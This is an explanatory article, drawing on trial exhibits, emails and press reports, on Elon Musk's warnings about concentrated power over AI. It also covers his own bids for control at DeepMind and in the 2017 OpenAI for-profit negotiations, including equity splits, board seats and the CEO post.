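# Elon Musk's pursuit of personal control over advanced AI projects

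## What has Musk warned about, and what does it take to control an AI company?

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. For about a decade he has warned against letting one company or person control advanced AI. Over the same period he has sought control, or at least the power to block others, in AI projects that he helped start or wanted to buy. Most of the disputes over these projects concern control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

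### Two fears

Musk has two separate fears about AI, which he often voices together. One is that AI will slip out of human control altogether. In the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), he compared humanity to an anthill in the path of a new road, which the builders flatten without bearing the ants any ill will. On the witness stand in April 2026, he compared AI to a "very smart child" that a parent can raise with good values but cannot control once it grows up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026).

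The other fear is that power will become concentrated: if an AI does exactly what its owner wants, the owner has a power that nobody else can match. This is the fear that bears on Musk's own conduct, because who owns a company affects whom its AI serves more than whether the AI obeys anyone.

Musk's plainest statements about concentrated power over AI come from private emails, now public in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages from his later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. On December 8, 2015, three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk sent his co-founder Sam Altman draft opening paragraphs for the announcement. He wrote that the lab would spread AI as broadly as possible, ensuring "that the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Altman sent back a rewrite an hour later that kept this idea.

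On February 22, 2016, Musk urged his co-founder Greg Brockman to raise pay offers because of competition from DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google had bought two years earlier. He wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of "their one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is a rival's description, and it probably refers to an idea of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, explains that Hassabis hoped to gather the best researchers into a single secluded project. Hassabis thought this offered the best chance of safe AI, but Musk thought it could let someone run the world.

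Two months later a *New York Times* reporter asked for Musk's response to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote to his aide Sam Teller that the wise course was to ensure that AI's power is "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". He added, "That is why we created OpenAI." Most of Musk's warnings are about companies, usually Google, but this one also covers individuals, and he made no exception for himself.

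He made the same argument in public, telling the Code Conference in June 2016 that AI's power should "not be concentrated in the hands of a few", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk shares views on tech, cars, and life during Code Conference*. He also said there that only one company's AI worried him, according to Hunter (2016), in *Musk Expects an Apple Car by 2020, Fears One Company's AI Use*. He was more explicit in a *Rolling Stone* interview, where he asked whether a few people at Google should control AGI without oversight, as reported in The Christian Post's *Elon Musk warns that AI could destroy humans*.

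Musk's best-known phrase on the subject, "immortal dictator", comes from the 2018 documentary. He said that if "one company or a small group of people" built a godlike superintelligence, they "could take over the world". A human tyrant at least dies, he said, but an AI would not, and then "you'd have an immortal dictator, from which we could never escape". *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* (Specktor, 2018) gives the full quotation. The phrase is also his hardest to classify, because the remark begins with a few people holding power and ends with the AI itself as the dictator. The first part is clearly a warning about concentrated power, but the "immortal dictator" could express either that fear or a fear of AI itself.

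The two fears can also call for opposite remedies. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), describes a dinner at which Musk and Altman discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They settled on many, because the systems would check one another. But in January 2016 an unnamed correspondent warned Musk that if powerful AI is hard to make safe, giving it to everyone also gives it to careless and malicious people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied to the group that the lab should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the results but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

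That one-word email shows that by early 2016 Musk had accepted a version of "widely distributed" in which the public shares the benefits while a small group keeps the technology. Much then depends on who belongs to that group and who can outvote whom.

### DeepMind, 2012–2014

Musk's concern about Google began with DeepMind. He met Hassabis in 2012, and Hassabis persuaded him that AI belonged on his list of threats to civilization. Musk then invested $5 million in the company, which Isaacson describes as a way to monitor its work. He also told his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about DeepMind. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, the two argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page thought it would simply be the next stage of evolution and accused Musk of being a "specist", someone biased toward his own species.

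At the end of that year, Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money for a competing offer. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet. According to Isaacson, Musk argued that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry". Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Musk's attempt never reached DeepMind's board, according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023). His $5 million investment had given him insight into the company but no power to stop its sale.

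Why Hassabis preferred Google is not entirely clear. The LessWrong reviewer thinks it was because Google could credibly promise enough computing power and Musk's funding looked doubtful, but accounts conflict on which buyer offered DeepMind more independence. Mallaby writes that Musk was still bitter a year later and, if he could not build AI himself, wanted nobody to build it. Musk says his concern was safety. He testified in 2026 that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "speciesist", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. His words on the Skype call fit both accounts, because he objected to one particular controller without making clear whether he would have minded a different one.

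As a concession, Page offered a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk decided it was worthless. According to Mallaby, Hassabis came away believing that Musk and another guest, the investor Reid Hoffman, had feigned good faith while listening to DeepMind's plans and then used those plans to set up a competitor.

### OpenAI as a charity

The competitor began with an email from Altman on May 25, 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When the right use wasn't obvious, five people would decide: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

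By November the plan had become a Delaware nonprofit whose board would start with Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would then elect two outsiders by majority vote. Its bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in an email that the structure "doesn't seem optimal", partly because a nonprofit salary combined with stock in Altman's start-up incubator muddied people's incentives. He suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. In 2026 he testified that the people who build AGI should be "unencumbered" by the need for financial returns, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). He had used the same word in his December 2015 draft, but the November email shows that he was less attached to the nonprofit form than his testimony suggests.

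OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on December 11 as a nonprofit research company with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted that day. The copy now on OpenAI's website ends the phrase at "as possible", without "safely". The nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation and controls the for-profit company that OpenAI later set up.

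The announcement also put the founding donors' combined commitments at $1 billion, a figure that was Musk's idea. Brockman had planned around $100 million, but Musk told him this would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide," Musk wrote. Under cross-examination in 2026, he said he had given $38 million in strictly monetary terms, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That was still a large sum for a young charity, and Musk argued that his reputation and ideas were contributions too.

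### The levers of control

As a charity, OpenAI had no shareholders in 2015, so power over it depended on board seats and money. An ordinary company has more means of control, and one person need not hold them all.

Equity is ownership in a company. It usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote, and a cap table lists what percentage each owner holds. Voting power is the share of votes a person can cast, which may be quite different from their share of equity. For example, some companies issue dual-class shares, where one class of stock carries more votes per share than the other. When a company issues new stock to other people, each existing owner's percentage falls, which is called dilution.

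Shareholders control a company indirectly, through its board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the usual reference point for American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and it normally decides by majority. Holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove directors, with or without a reason, so they can get their way by changing the board. But they cannot bypass it. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) describes a case in which a Delaware court struck down a majority owner's attempt to appoint officers without going through the board.

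The chief executive (CEO) makes the daily decisions, including whom to hire and, at an AI company, which models to train and when to release them. A CEO whom the board can dismiss can lose that power. Board control, the ability to choose or outvote a majority of the directors, is a stronger position because it includes the power to remove the CEO.

An invented company shows how far ownership and control can come apart. It has 100 shares, a five-member board and a founder named Marta.

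- Marta owns 20 shares, but hers carry ten votes each and the other 80 carry one. She casts 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. She can replace any director who opposes her, and so she decides who is CEO, with a fifth of the equity.
- Now give Marta 60 shares with one vote each. Investors own the other 40 as a separate class, and the company's charter lets that class elect three of the five directors. Marta owns most of the company and loses board votes three to two. The board can fire her as CEO. She cannot remove the investors' directors without cause, because only the class that elected them may do that. If the company then issues 50 new shares to somebody else, her stake falls from 60% to 40%.

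A Delaware court heard a case similar to Marta's second situation in *Klaassen v. Allegro*. According to Vice Chancellor Laster's opinion, Eldon Klaassen held nearly all of a software company's common stock and a majority of its votes, but the board dismissed him as CEO. He sued for a ruling that he still had the job.

A minority owner can also have a veto without having control, because company rules may require more than a simple majority for certain decisions. If a merger needs two-thirds of the votes, anyone with just over a third can block it but cannot force it through. Several of Musk's requests make more sense as attempts to gain this kind of veto than as attempts to gain control.

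A donor who owns no shares and has one board vote, or none, can still pressure an organization that cannot pay its bills without him. He loses that influence once someone else is willing to fund it. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors in 2026 that Musk had used his funding promises to bully the other founders, and had stopped his $5 million quarterly donations in the middle of the 2017 talks. Musk said he stopped donating because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

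Two legal terms recur in the later disputes. A controlled company is a listed company in which one holder has most of the votes. It is exempt from some rules on independent directors. A public benefit corporation, or "B-corp" in the founders' 2017 emails, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This status does not determine who chooses the directors. Under Delaware law, other shareholders can challenge a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder unless independent directors or disinterested shareholders approved it, or its terms are fair.

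### The episodes in order

The entries for 2017 and 2018 follow the timeline in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), which gives OpenAI's side of its dispute with Musk.

- September 2017: Musk and his co-founders negotiate over a for-profit OpenAI, and he asks for most of the equity and initial control.
- January–February 2018: Musk argues that OpenAI should join Tesla, then leaves its board.
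- March 2023: Musk starts xAI.
- January 2024: Musk asks for about 25% of the votes at Tesla.
- 2024: Musk sues OpenAI, Altman and Brockman.
- February 2025: Musk leads a bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit.
- February 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- April 2026: The lawsuit against OpenAI goes to trial in Oakland, California.

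## What control did Musk ask for at OpenAI in 2017?

Musk asked for most of the shares, a majority of the first board and the post of CEO in a new for-profit company that would carry on OpenAI's work. The company never began operating, so these terms remained proposals. The evidence for them comes from emails, text messages and notes from 2017, which became public through his lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, and from testimony in 2026, when Musk and his co-founders were opponents in court. The documents and testimony agree on the main terms. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that he had at first wanted a majority stake and four of seven board seats.

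### Why a for-profit company came up

In December 2016, about a year after OpenAI's launch, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on course to catch DeepMind. He wrote that making it a nonprofit might have been "the wrong move" because people felt less urgency. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the email among the trial exhibits.

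Brockman and Sutskever came to a similar view because of the cost of computing. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and it kept improving as they gave it more computing power. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips in a single large experiment, so a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to stay competitive. A month later he proposed going from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million to buy them and $5–6 million to run them over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to rise exponentially, though he thought AGI would ultimately need "less than $10B in hardware".

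Sutskever probably meant the $10 billion figure to sound reachable, but it was roughly 300 times OpenAI's 2017 income of about $33 million, which came mostly from donors. OpenAI (2025), in its counterclaims against Musk, described the need as billions of dollars every year, much more than Sutskever's figure, which was a total and covered only hardware. Donations looked inadequate on either figure. A charity cannot sell shares, so the founders began to consider a company in which supporters could invest.

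On July 13, Musk met Brockman and Sutskever to discuss merging with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and the conversation turned to OpenAI's structure. That evening Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his liaison to OpenAI, that Musk had said a nonprofit was right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's AI plans and called it "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should stay a research nonprofit through 2017, become a for-profit in 2018 and turn into a government project at an unspecified later date.

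On August 11, OpenAI's program beat one of the world's best players in one-on-one Dota. "Time to make the next step for OpenAI," Musk wrote to his co-founders that night. "This is the triggering event." By then they broadly agreed that they needed a company. Needing billions of dollars was a reason to sell shares to many investors, but it left open whether one person should own most of them.

### How much of the company

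The highest figure comes from Altman, who told the jury in May 2026 that an "early number" from Musk was 90% of the equity (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Altman said Musk then softened, "but it always was a majority". Altman was a defendant in the case and was testifying nearly nine years after the event.

Zilis's notes from the time give some indirect support to the 90% figure. On August 28, 2017, after a long conversation with Brockman and Sutskever, she wrote to Musk that Brockman still leaned toward an equal split, which she thought was wrong. She guessed that the two would each settle for a stake slightly more than a tenth the size of Musk's. That suggests the terms under discussion gave them less, which would fit a very large share for Musk, though not necessarily 90%. Musk replied seven minutes later that the notes were "very annoying"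 and that she should encourage the pair to start their own company.

By September 4 the figure was lower. In text messages between Zilis and Brockman that evening, one of them wrote that Musk had "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, while the transcript in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* attributes it to Brockman. Either way, it is a second-hand report of Musk's position, written during the talks by someone dealing with him directly.

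The most exact numbers are in a cap table that Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's family office, emailed to Musk that month. The table, Exhibit 153 in the trial, lists 51.20% for Musk and 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to The Verge. That leaves 15.77% for everyone else, including a reserve for employees.

Birchall described this table as a tidier version of the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing", so it shows their offer rather than Musk's own demand. By September, these two co-founders were offering Musk a majority, at the bottom of the range he had insisted on. Each of them would have received a stake more than a fifth the size of Musk's, about twice what Zilis had thought would satisfy them.

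Musk rejected a cap table from the pair that month. "Guys, you are pushing too hard here," he wrote. "I'm not ok with this." It is unclear whether that table was the 51.20% version. In the same exchange, Brockman discussed how much each founder could invest and suggested that Sutskever might put in more than $2.5 million if the others lent him money against stock he owned. The co-founders evidently expected to pay for some of their shares, as Musk would for his.

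### Three board seats or four

If all the power rested with the board, Zilis asked Brockman on September 4, "what power does having a certain % of shares have?" Under the proposal she had heard, Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more, regardless of how much of the company he owned. The seats mattered more for daily control, but owning 51.20% would still have entitled him to about half the company's value and normally to a majority in any vote of all the shareholders together, such as a vote on a merger.

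Three seats would not have given Musk control of a seven-member board. The next proposal, from Sutskever, would have brought him closer, with three seats for Musk and one each for Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. On that six-member board, Musk could have blocked any decision, since a tie normally defeats a motion, but he would have needed one co-founder's vote to pass anything.

Musk replied at 12:40 a.m. on September 13. He wanted investors in the Preferred A round, the first sale of stock to investors, to have the right to fill "four (not three) seats" on the board. He expected to hold a large majority of that round. Holders of common stock, the class meant for founders and employees, would elect the other three directors. In practice these would be the three co-founders, unless they left or lost the confidence of most common shareholders. As in Marta's second company, a class of investors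 would choose most of the directors, but here Musk would control that class.

The extra seat turned a three-to-three deadlock into a four-to-three majority. Musk acknowledged that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

Musk aimed to expand the board to twelve members, or probably sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". The new seats would go to the main investor in each later funding round, to allies and to independent directors. Adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors.

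Musk calculated his final position using the sixteen-member board, where his four seats would be a quarter of the total. He called this "25% influence" and his "min comfort level". Adding the co-founders' three seats, he counted seven of the sixteen votes for "we". The table shows the equivalent figures for the other board sizes. Musk's email gave no rule for ordinary decisions, so the table is based on a simple majority with every seat filled.

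| Directors | Musk's seats | Votes to pass an ordinary decision | What his seats could do | Votes to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Sutskever's suggestion) | 3 (50%) | 4 | Block, but not pass | Not specified |
| 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 | Pass anything alone | 6 |
| 8 | 4 (50%) | 5 | Block, but not pass | 7 |
| 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 | Pass with three others | 11 |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 9 | Pass with five others | 15 |

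On a seven-member board, Musk's side could have made nearly any decision even if Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all objected. That included choosing the CEO, setting the budget, approving the purchase of a chip company and deciding whether to release a powerful model.

The exception was the board's own membership. With four votes, Musk could have dismissed a co-founder from his job but not removed him from the board, which took six. The co-founders, with three votes, could not remove Musk either. Any two directors could keep a newcomer out, so either side could have refused an eighth member. The eighth seat mattered most because filling it would have ended Musk's majority. Whether he would have let that happen became the main dispute among the founders.

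Musk did not plan to fill his four board seats at once. If he had started with only himself on the board, the co-founders would have outnumbered him three to one, but he could have taken control whenever he chose by filling his other seats. Keeping control would have required his appointees to stay loyal. If one had sided with the co-founders, they would have gained the majority, and under Musk's own rule he could have removed that person only with the votes of all the other directors.

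Bloomberg reported from the trial that Musk would have appointed four directors to a 12-member board. This was a later stage of the same plan that would have given him four of seven seats. A majority of twelve is seven, so his four directors would have needed three more votes, either from the co-founders or from any three of the other directors.

With sixteen directors, Musk could not have passed or blocked an ordinary decision on his own. He would still have had a veto over who joined the board and over his own removal from it, but nine other directors could have replaced him as CEO. Musk accepted this, writing that "we should probably lose" if everybody else they had invited turned out to be truly against them.

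Musk also told Sutskever that the arithmetic would hardly matter, since in his experience boards of good, smart people almost never had a fight that one vote decided. If so, Sutskever's three seats would have served Musk nearly as well. Musk's insistence on a fourth suggests that he wanted protection in the rare case of a real fight. Brockman's testimony supports this. He told the jury that he and Sutskever had proposed sharing control during the talks and that Musk refused after thinking for several minutes, according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*.

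### The CEO post and the new corporation

The evidence that Musk asked to be CEO is a letter that Sutskever sent on behalf of himself and Brockman on September 20, 2017. They wrote that Musk had told them he needed to be CEO "so that everyone will know that you are the one who is in charge", though he had also said he hated being a CEO. The letter was written at the time, but it is their account of a conversation. Musk replied angrily nine minutes later and did not dispute that account.

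Altman wanted the title too. In the same letter, Brockman and Sutskever told him that they did not understand why it was so important to him and that his reasons kept changing. Zilis had written to Birchall in August that Brockman "100% doesn't want to run it".

As CEO, Musk would have run the company with nobody able to overrule him while the board had seven directors, because he would have chosen four of them. OpenAI's counterclaims describe this combination of the CEO post, majority ownership and a board majority as a demand for "sole control", at least in the short term, which is a fair description of the plan's first stage.

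It was less clear how much time Musk would have spent on the job. In August, Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give him more control if he gave the company more time. They feared that if he spent too little time there, he would lack the context to make good decisions. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week would be enough to win him "near full control".

Meanwhile Musk was setting up the company. According to notes of a September call published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), he told Brockman and Sutskever that they needed to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic", perhaps a B-corp, which he had never heard of until Altman mentioned it. He said the nonprofit should "still exist in some form" and that they should not lose the moral high ground. He promised to work out the details the next day and start the process.

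Musk later texted Zilis and others that they should start on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya", and that he still hadn't heard from Altman. On September 15, on Musk's instructions, Birchall registered a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes this as Musk carrying out his own plan. The registration looks more cooperative in light of the text message, at least toward Brockman and Sutskever, who knew about the company in advance and had discussed its name with Musk.

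The registration is good evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit company, but weaker evidence of the control he wanted, because the founders were still negotiating shares and board seats. The talks collapsed five days later.

### Musk's reasons

Musk told the jury that "initial control would make sense" because he would be "providing almost all the money", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. This fits his 2017 email, in which he expected to hold most of the first investment round. He was already OpenAI's main donor. In private notes from November 2017, Brockman recorded Musk complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash donations.

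Investors who put up most of the money often get most of the votes, but this argument supports Musk's control only during the first stage, when he would have provided most of the funding. The August talks concerned a first raise of about $100 million, which Brockman and Sutskever considered too small, and Zilis suggested between $200 million and $1 billion. If Sutskever was right that AGI might take close to $10 billion in hardware, even the largest of these sums was about a tenth of the eventual cost.

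Musk also wanted control because he distrusted what might happen without him. Zilis told Birchall in August 2017 that Musk wanted it "to prevent this from going squirrely", meaning off course. According to OpenAI's 2026 post, he said he needed full control because he had "been burned by not having it in the past". The post does not name the occasion, but he may have meant DeepMind, which he had invested in and then failed to stop Google from buying.

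Musk had this concern before the talks about a for-profit began. In October 2015, before OpenAI existed, he told Altman that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. The next month, when he offered SpaceX stock to OpenAI's future staff, he said he could "pretty much do what I want" at SpaceX because it was private. He seems to have regarded this freedom as normal and useful. Of his reasons, distrust best explains the fourth board seat, which would have let him overrule his co-founders if he thought they were going wrong.

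The Mars explanation comes from OpenAI, which says Musk told the others on a call during the negotiations that he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. In its 2026 post, OpenAI adds that he said he "needed and deserved" a majority. The $80 billion figure appears in OpenAI's later accounts, which it wrote while fighting him in court. But in a passage of his November 2017 notes about a conversation with Zilis, Brockman wrote that Musk would not put his personal money at risk for OpenAI because he was "not going to give up on mars".

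If the account is accurate, Musk had a very valuable company in mind. With 51.20% and no dilution, his stake would have been worth $80 billion once the company reached about $156 billion. The company would have had to be worth more as new investors came in and his percentage fell. Paying for a city on Mars was a reason to own a large part of such a company, but not to appoint four directors or be CEO, since non-voting shares would have paid for the city just as well.

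## Would that control have been temporary, and why did his co-founders refuse it?

Musk said in 2017, and again in court in 2026, that his control of the new company would have been brief. He probably would have lost his majority of the shares quickly, but he could have kept his majority on the board as long as he wanted, because under the rules he proposed nobody could join the board without his side's consent. Brockman and Sutskever were willing to let him run the company for two or three years, but they wanted a guarantee that his control would then end, which he never gave.

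### How fast his shares would have shrunk

Musk claimed initial control in an email of September 13, 2017, but added that this "will change quickly". In April 2026 he told the jury that more investors would join, which "would mean I did not have control over time", according to Bloomberg. He compared OpenAI with Tesla, where he said he had begun with a majority and now owned about 15%, Ortutay reported.

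The arithmetic of shares mostly supports him. If he had started with the 51.20% in Birchall's cap table, with one vote per share, and had bought none of the stock issued later, he would have lost his majority once new investors held about 2.3% of the company, so almost any sale of new shares to outsiders would have been enough. His stake would have fallen to 25% when new investors held about 51%, and to 15%, his Tesla level, when they held about 71%. If the company had sold a fifth of itself to new investors in each funding round, he would have had 41% after one round, 33% after two and 21% after four.

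His stake would have shrunk less if investors had valued the company more highly. Sutskever's upper estimate for the hardware that AGI would need was $10 billion. If the company had raised that much at a valuation of $20 billion, including the new money, investors would have received a 50% stake and Musk would have kept 25.6%. At $200 billion, they would have received 5% and he would have kept 48.6%. Investors would presumably have paid the higher price if the company looked close to AGI, which is when his co-founders most wanted his power to have declined.

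He could also have bought some of the new shares himself.

| New shares as a part of the whole company | Musk's stake if he buys none of them | Musk's stake if he buys half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 2.3% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| 51.2% | 25.0% | 50.6% |
| 70.7% | 15.0% | 50.4% |

Musk could have stayed above 50% indefinitely by buying half of every later share issue, but that would have cost him $5 billion of a $10 billion raise. If Brockman was right in November 2017 that Musk would not risk his personal money on OpenAI, he probably wouldn't have done it. The real OpenAI also turned out to need far more money, and has raised more than $100 billion since setting up its for-profit arm in 2019, according to Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026). With fundraising on that scale, Musk's percentage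 would very likely have fallen a long way.

### Why the board could have stayed at seven

Tesla is a poor guide to what would have happened on OpenAI's board. Tesla's shareholders elect its directors, so an owner has less say over who they are as his stake shrinks, though Musk is still CEO. In his plan for OpenAI, his four seats came with the Preferred A stock, and later investors would have bought other classes. His stake could have fallen to 15% and he would still have filled all four seats. He would have lost his majority only if more directors had joined the board.

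The founders never turned the proposal into a charter or a shareholder agreement, so any account of how it would have worked is an inference from Musk's email. Any two of the seven directors could have refused a new director, so Musk's four appointees could have kept their majority by refusing every candidate.

The co-founders could also have refused Musk's candidates, which would have stopped him from packing the board with friends. But their veto was less useful than his, because if each side had rejected the other's candidates, the board would have stayed at seven, with four seats for Musk, and he would have remained in charge.

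Musk would have lost control only if he had accepted two more directors. With an eighth director, he could no longer have passed decisions alone, but his four votes could still have blocked anything. With a ninth, the other five directors could have overruled him if they all agreed. Adding the ninth would have required seven of the eight existing votes, so Musk's side could have refused that person too. The new directors also did not have to be independent of him. His email set aside seats for each "new lead investor/ally", and an eighth director who usually sided with Musk would have given him five votes out of eight.

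The need for money was the main pressure on Musk to let the board grow. An investor putting in hundreds of millions of dollars could have demanded a seat, and a company that needed billions could not have refused such investors for long. Musk seems to have expected this. He described a board of twelve or sixteen in some detail, which would have been odd if he meant to stop at seven. His promise that control would change quickly was probably sincere, but it had no date and nobody could have held him to it.

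### What the co-founders asked for in August

Musk already knew that Brockman and Sutskever wanted something firmer, because Zilis had told him on August 28 in the notes that he called "very annoying". The notes, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gives in full, list seven unanswered questions, and the first two are about control.

One question was whether Musk required absolute control even in the short term. Brockman and Sutskever wondered about a "creative overrule provision" for cases where everyone else disagreed with him. By everyone else, they meant a broader group than themselves and Altman, perhaps a larger board.

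Musk's co-founders were also concerned about how long his control would last. Zilis recorded their one non-negotiable demand, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Power over the company had to be shared after the first two to three years, whatever had happened to the three co-founders by then. As Zilis understood them, Musk could have nearly full control until then if he spent enough time on the company.

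By late August, the co-founders had largely conceded initial control to Musk. He said it would end soon, and they were content to wait up to three years. They still disagreed with him about whether he would be bound to give it up.

Zilis is a good witness on this point because she worked for Musk and had no obvious reason to make the co-founders' demand sound more principled than it was. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon" because Musk was so hard to reach, according to Piedmont Exedra. She also wrote that she was passing on what she had heard without advocating any of it.

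The matter was still open on September 4, when Zilis and Brockman texted about the board. One of them expected it to grow to at least seven members "pretty quick" and wrote that the real question was when it would become a traditional board, "if in fact transitions". Musk's email of September 13 did not settle this, because it gave a target size and a rule for admitting directors but no deadline and no override.

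Brockman's testimony suggests that the omission was deliberate. Reuters reported that he told the jury Musk had said he would decide for himself when to give up full control. Brockman, like Altman, was a defendant, but his account fits the email, whose terms would have let Musk choose when to do so.

Brockman also described a meeting in August 2017 that started warmly. Musk had recently given Teslas to some of OpenAI's staff, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. When they discussed a division of equity that Musk disliked, he said "I decline," got up and came round the table so fast that Brockman feared Musk would hit him. Musk picked up the painting and left, saying he would withhold new funding until they had sorted things out. Reuters attributes his anger to the equity split, while Piedmont Exedra's account of the same testimony also mentions control. Brockman told the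 jury that equity was important but that control was the issue they could not solve.

Sutskever objected more mildly, testifying that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur but that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

### The "Honest Thoughts" email

Even without a guarantee, the co-founders "came close to accepting" Musk's terms, as OpenAI has acknowledged. Musk had ended his September 13 email by praising the quality of the discussion and writing that he had "a really good feeling about this". On September 19, as they considered their final commitment, Brockman and Sutskever realized, by their own account, that they had made a mistake.

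The next afternoon Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves "easily firable". But they said they had been careless about what his control would mean for the world. They had not seriously considered what would happen if the company succeeded, because it had seemed hubristic to do so.

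Musk's co-founders objected that the structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they said the negotiation had shown them how much absolute control mattered to him, citing his wish to be CEO. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would choose to keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary".

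Musk had apparently told his co-founders that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, writing that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be "much more important than any individual". The deal also included a non-solicit agreement, which normally bars people who leave from recruiting their former colleagues, so the co-founders could have left but would have had trouble taking the team with them.

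They then wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one. It was therefore a bad idea, they argued, to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could create another structure without that risk.

This argument applies even if Musk had good intentions, because a controller who was sincere in 2017 could have changed his mind in 2022, when control was worth more and his reasons for keeping it might have seemed better. Musk could have kept the board at seven members for as long as he liked, which supports the claim that he had a path to lasting control.

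"Absolute" was too strong, though, because even with four of the seven seats, Musk could not have removed a co-founder from the board. Brockman and Sutskever's email also did not describe the safer structure or repeat the August demand for a limit of two to three years. Musk, who was expecting a signature, could have taken the email as a rejection of the whole deal.

### Musk ends the talks

Nine minutes later, Musk wrote, "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told his co-founders they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. "Discussions are over," he added.

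Within an hour he wrote again to say that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". At that moment, then, he was withdrawing from the company altogether, not using the money to force the co-founders into a company under his control. But he did not offer what they had been asking for since August. If he expected his control to change quickly, he would have given up little by agreeing to a clause ending it after three years, and the clause would have addressed most of the objections in their email.

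Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else.

The threat to stop funding may not have changed much. Ortutay dates Musk's contributions from December 2015 to May 2017. If so, the regular donations had already ended when he made the threat. But Piedmont Exedra puts the cut-off in 2018 and reports Brockman's view that Musk meant it to press the others into agreeing. Musk did, however, keep paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020.

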